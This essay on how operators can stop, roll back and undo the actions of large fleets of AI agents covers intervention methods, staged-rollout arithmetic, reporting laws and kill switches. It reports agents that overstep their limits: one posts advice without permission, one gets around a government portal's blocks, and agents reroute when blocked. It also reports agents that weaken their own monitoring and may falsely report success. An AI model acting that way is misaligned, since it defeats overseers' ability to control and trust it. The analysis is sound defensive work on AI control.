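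Fast repair works best for reversible harm. It can stop an agent from giving bad advice tomorrow, but it can't recall an email or get back stolen savings. Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that monitoring and repair cannot reduce the shared risk of irreversible harm at all, so only prevention can. That conclusion depends on their assumption that a reviewer never stops an irreversible action in time. They concede that it weakens if review blocks some of these actions, and Claude Code's automatic mode does block many dangerous commands.

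A fix also reaches every agent, so it can introduce another shared fault. The GPT-4o update did so even though OpenAI meant it as an improvement. This is a reason to release even repairs to a few agents first, although doing so leaves the others exposed to the original fault for longer.

Some agents would miss the repair because people who run OpenClaw on their own computers choose when to update, and some never will. Even if a provider updated everyone overnight, the new model would not remove instructions that attackers had already planted in agents' memories, so the operator would still have to search for them.

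## Can operators stop and undo what agents do in time?

One fix can correct every agent that shares a model, but the agents may do a lot of harm before the operator applies it. The harm depends on how long the operator takes to notice the fault and stop the agents, and on how many of their actions are reversible.

### What it takes to stop an agent

Operators can intervene in several ways, from pausing one agent to shutting down the whole service. All of them need preparation.

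| Intervention | What the operator needs beforehand | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | A stop signal that the software checks before every tool call | Requests already on their way to a shop or bank |
| Revoke its credentials | A list of all its logins, and outside services that act on the withdrawal quickly | Tokens that work until they expire |
| Block a tool or destination for all agents | A rule that every agent's proxy picks up within minutes | Other routes to the same result |
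| Withdraw a model version | An older version in working order, and enough processors to run it | Notes and plans that the withdrawn model wrote |
| Shut down all agents | Control over timers and sub-agents as well as the main loops | Half-finished jobs, and users without a service |
| Restore a snapshot | A copy from before the fault, and knowledge of when the fault began | Everything the agent did outside its own machine |

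Suppose the freelance writer's agent starts sending invoices to the wrong magazines. If its harness checks for a stop signal only at the start of a run, the agent will finish a long job even if an operator tries to stop it halfway through. Checking before each tool call would stop it within seconds. The check has to run where the agent can't change it, because OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring. Muse's Sentinel could refuse all traffic leaving one VM, but an attacker who took over that VM, as NebuSec did, could disable the Sentinel. Meta would then have to pause the VM from the server that hosts it.

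Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the operator has lost track of where the agent is running, because the mailbox or shop will reject its requests. It can be slow, though, because many services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer. A one-hour token may keep working for up to an hour after the operator cancels it. A credential proxy is faster, because the operator only has to stop the proxy from adding the password to the agent's requests.

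Blocking one tool for all users works well when the operator knows which tool is faulty. If one airline's connector starts booking the wrong dates, the operator can block it without affecting email or calendars. But agents tend to look for another way when something stops them, so some would probably book through the airline's website instead.

An operator can withdraw a faulty model quickly because the model runs on shared servers, where the operator can redirect requests without touching ten million VMs. But agents in the middle of a job will carry on from a transcript that the faulty model wrote. If that model wrongly recorded that the user had approved a payment, its replacement may well make the payment.

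### Work that carries on after the stop

Taking a faulty chatbot offline prevents further harm, but shutting down a personal agent's VM may not stop the agent, because some of its current jobs and scheduled tasks run outside the VM. The timers that wake the VM must run outside it. If the operator shuts down the VMs but leaves the timers on, the agents will start working again at the next scheduled task, such as a morning briefing.

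Timers also cause trouble when the service returns. After a six-hour shutdown, ten million agents that each run an hourly check have 60 million checks waiting. The harness should run each agent's overdue check once instead of six times, and spread out the restarts so that the servers don't fail under the load.

Sub-agents need their own stop signals, because pausing only a dot could leave its threads in ChatGPT Work or Codex running. The harness therefore has to record which agent started which and pass the stop signal to each sub-agent.

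Agents can also collect copies of credentials in browser sessions, settings files and notes. Microsoft's repair agent once saved new login tokens for later use. An operator that revoked only the tokens it had issued would have missed them. Changing the password at the outside service may end more of these sessions, but it can also log out the agent's owner.

Some jobs, such as booking flights and a hotel for a trip, are worse half done than finished or never started. Operators should therefore normally wait until a safe point, such as just before the first payment, to pause an agent, unless its next step would cause harm.

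Shutting down every agent can also harm users. Suppose, as a guess, that in any given hour one agent in 1,000 has a job that can't wait, such as paying the rent on the day it is due. Shutting down ten million agents would then make 10,000 people an hour miss something that matters. That is justified if a fault is causing 100,000 failures an hour, but if the fault causes 100, the shutdown does more harm unless each failure is at least 100 times as bad as a missed job. An operator that can block one tool or pause one group of agents will seldom face this choice.

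### What nobody can take back

Restoring a snapshot reverses only changes inside the agent's own environment, such as damaged files or a false note in its memory. Undoing anything else depends on other people. A shop may cancel an order or refund a card payment, perhaps for a fee, but a bank transfer to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within minutes. Nobody can take back information that a recipient has read in an email. In Robb's keyboard sale, restoring Muse to its state from the day before would not have removed his address from the buyer's phone.

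Restoring a snapshot can make an agent repeat an action. Suppose the writer's agent sends an invoice at ten, and at noon the operator restores the copy from nine. The agent now has no record of the invoice, finds that the magazine still owes money, and sends a second one. To prevent this, the operator needs a log of outside actions that it doesn't roll back with the agent, and the harness has to compare the restored notes with that log before the agent resumes. For payments, the harness can put a unique number on each request so that the bank or shop ignores a repeat.

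A snapshot must also predate the fault to remove it. If an attacker planted a note in March, a snapshot from May still contains it. Restoring a February snapshot would remove the note, but also every appointment and preference the agent has stored since. Deleting only the bad note is much better if source labels help the operator find it.

### Failures by the hour

Suppose a faulty update reaches ten million agents. Each acts once an hour and 1% of the actions fail, which makes 100,000 failures an hour. In a staged rollout, the operator would first release the update to a small share of agents, and widen it only if nothing went wrong. With 1% of agents on the new version, there would be 1,000 failures an hour. In general,

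failures = N × p × T

where N is the number of agents with the update, p is the number of failures per agent per hour (here 0.01) and T is the number of hours until the operator has detected the fault and stopped it. Multiplying by the average cost of a failure gives the harm in money.

T is not quite the same in the two cases, because a fault is easier to notice when more agents have it. Suppose one user in 20 complains at once and the operator needs 50 complaints to see a pattern. It then notices after 1,000 failures, which takes 36 seconds after a full release and an hour after a release to 1%. If noticing takes k failures and responding takes another D hours, the total is

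failures = k + N × p × D

The first term does not depend on how many agents have the update. A staged rollout reduces the second term, which covers the time people spend reading complaints, finding the cause and deciding what to do.

| Total failures, if the operator notices after 1,000 | Release to all ten million | Release to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People respond in two hours | 201,000 | 3,000 |
| Software stops the update in five minutes | 9,300 | 1,080 |

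With these numbers, a staged rollout with a slow human response does less harm than a full release with a fast automatic one. An operator can also combine a staged rollout with an automatic response. How much time people have to respond is uncertain. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) quotes Arvind Parthasarathi, chief executive of the security company CYGNVS, as saying that some AI incidents go "from zero to max in 90 minutes", but he gives no details of the cases.

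Staged rollouts work best for common faults. If only one action in 100,000 failed, 1% of the agents would produce one failure an hour, and the operator would probably widen the release without noticing. A stage can also be too short to reveal a fault. The Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and a fault in how an agent pays monthly bills could take a month to show. Staged rollouts also don't help with faults that come from outside the release, such as an attacker's mass email or a change the owner of a connector makes to it. These faults reach everyone at once, and the operator has to block the sender or the connector.

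Security fixes are a harder case because a delay leaves most agents exposed. Suppose an attack takes over 100 agents an hour, and there is a 2% chance that the fix contains a fault as bad as the one above. Releasing the fix to everyone would cause about 4,000 failures on average (2% of 201,000). Testing it on 1% of agents for a day first would let the attack take over about 2,400 more agents. The expected damage is close, because a hijacked agent usually does more damage than a failed task. If the attack took over 1,000 agents an hour, the operator should release the fix to everyone immediately.

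### Two hours at Meta and twelve weeks in Australia

Delays in real incidents have ranged from hours to months. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the incorrect advice, which gave engineers access to large amounts of data they had no right to see. The exposure lasted about two hours according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), and slightly longer according to ITPro. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level.

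Pausing the agent would not have ended this exposure, because a person had carried out its advice. Somebody had to find the change and reverse it. Srikumar and Nguyen use the case to argue for real-time monitoring, but a monitor that followed only the agent could have checked only the forum post, which came before the harm.

The Australian case took much longer. In June 2026 OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines in an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. The agent read internal program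 files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

The dates below come mostly from emails and texts released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in order.

| Event | Australian date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
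| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 4 days |

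(TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from breach to notice, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.)

The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs, and by then the run had long ended, so a stop button would not have helped. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why.

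OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then wrote to a mailbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. Any attacker who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime, so an early, incomplete warning would have been more useful to the agency than a complete one a month later.

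The break-in at Hugging Face falls between the two cases. OpenAI learned of it after about a week. By then the intrusion was over and the FBI already knew, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. For the hypothetical update, a week's delay would mean 16.8 million failures after a full release and 168,000 after a release to 1%. A fault that caused a failure one time in a hundred would be unlikely to go unnoticed for a week, but a less noticeable one might.

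### Who has to report, and how soon

California and New York set deadlines for reporting "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and allows 15 days from discovery. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois will have similar requirements from the start of 2027 and will also require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

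The reporting duty applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) distinguishes this duty from heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework, that apply only to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's fines for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large developers. Buying an AI application doesn't make a business a developer, so a company running 5,000 workflow agents on a rented model would normally have no duty to report under either law.

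The definition of an incident excludes much more. The text published by the New York State Senate and the copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) use the same four categories. Two require death or bodily injury: one from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the other from loss of control over a model. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous acts such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

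The faulty update probably would not qualify. If each failure cost $50, the losses would take more than eight days to reach $1 billion, and accidentally mishandling someone's money is not one of the listed acts. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably falls outside too. If it had counted, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But OpenAI would have reported to a California state office, and neither law requires developers to tell the victim. Both laws also exempt these reports from public-records requests and provide only for anonymised annual summaries, so other operators would learn little in time to protect themselves.

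Ordinary lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than these deadlines do. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### Can a kill switch work on agents?

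Some politicians want operators to have an emergency shutdown for AI, usually called a kill switch. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, reported in September that New York's governor was considering one, following California's lead. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the idea carries over well to agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to specify those events in advance, but agents work in situations that nobody foresaw. Similarly, a rollback needs a defined safe state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has done something irreversible. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk but doesn't discuss model-level emergency stops.

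The objection about foreseeing events applies most to automatic switches that wait for a named event. A switch can respond to symptoms instead. If agents on a new version send three times as many emails as agents on the old one, software can halt the new version before anyone knows why. This requires a good comparison group, which a staged rollout provides. Without a comparison group, a rule that stopped all purchases whenever their number tripled would shut the service down on Black Friday. A rule based on symptoms also misses faults without symptoms, such as an agent falsely reporting success.

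Engineers can also put the switch out of the agent's reach. Blycha and colleagues describe a safety platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that confines each agent to a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine one that tries to leave. That deals with an agent that interferes with its own controls. But somebody had to foresee that an agent might try to leave the sandbox, and the Medicare agent probably wouldn't have triggered the quarantine, since its job was to visit websites.

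Better design can partly fix the shortage of safe states. A harness can divide a job into steps, pair each reversible step with one that cancels it, and leave the irreversible steps until last. For a trip, it would reserve a refundable hotel and hold the flights before paying for anything non-refundable. If an operator stops the job halfway, ordinary software makes the cancellations while the agent stays paused. This works for bookings, but not for an apology sent to an editor, which can't be cancelled.

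The harness can delay outgoing messages. If it holds every email for ten minutes, and a monitor spots a fault in the held emails and stops the agents within that time, no bad email leaves. If the response takes two hours, the hold prevents only about 17,000 of the 200,000 failures in the full release. An operator could use a longer hold for agents on a new version and shorten it as the version proves reliable. Most people would not mind an invoice leaving an hour late, but a bid in an online auction can't be delayed.

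Gardhouse and colleagues are right that these measures reduce what an agent can do on its own, which is much of the reason for having one. Blycha and colleagues argue, however, that a responsible director could not approve an agent without a way to limit and withdraw its authority. Operators can test their switches in advance by pausing a random 0.1% of agents for five minutes each month, at a safe point in their work. This would show how long the pause signal takes to arrive and whether any timers or sub-agents keep running.
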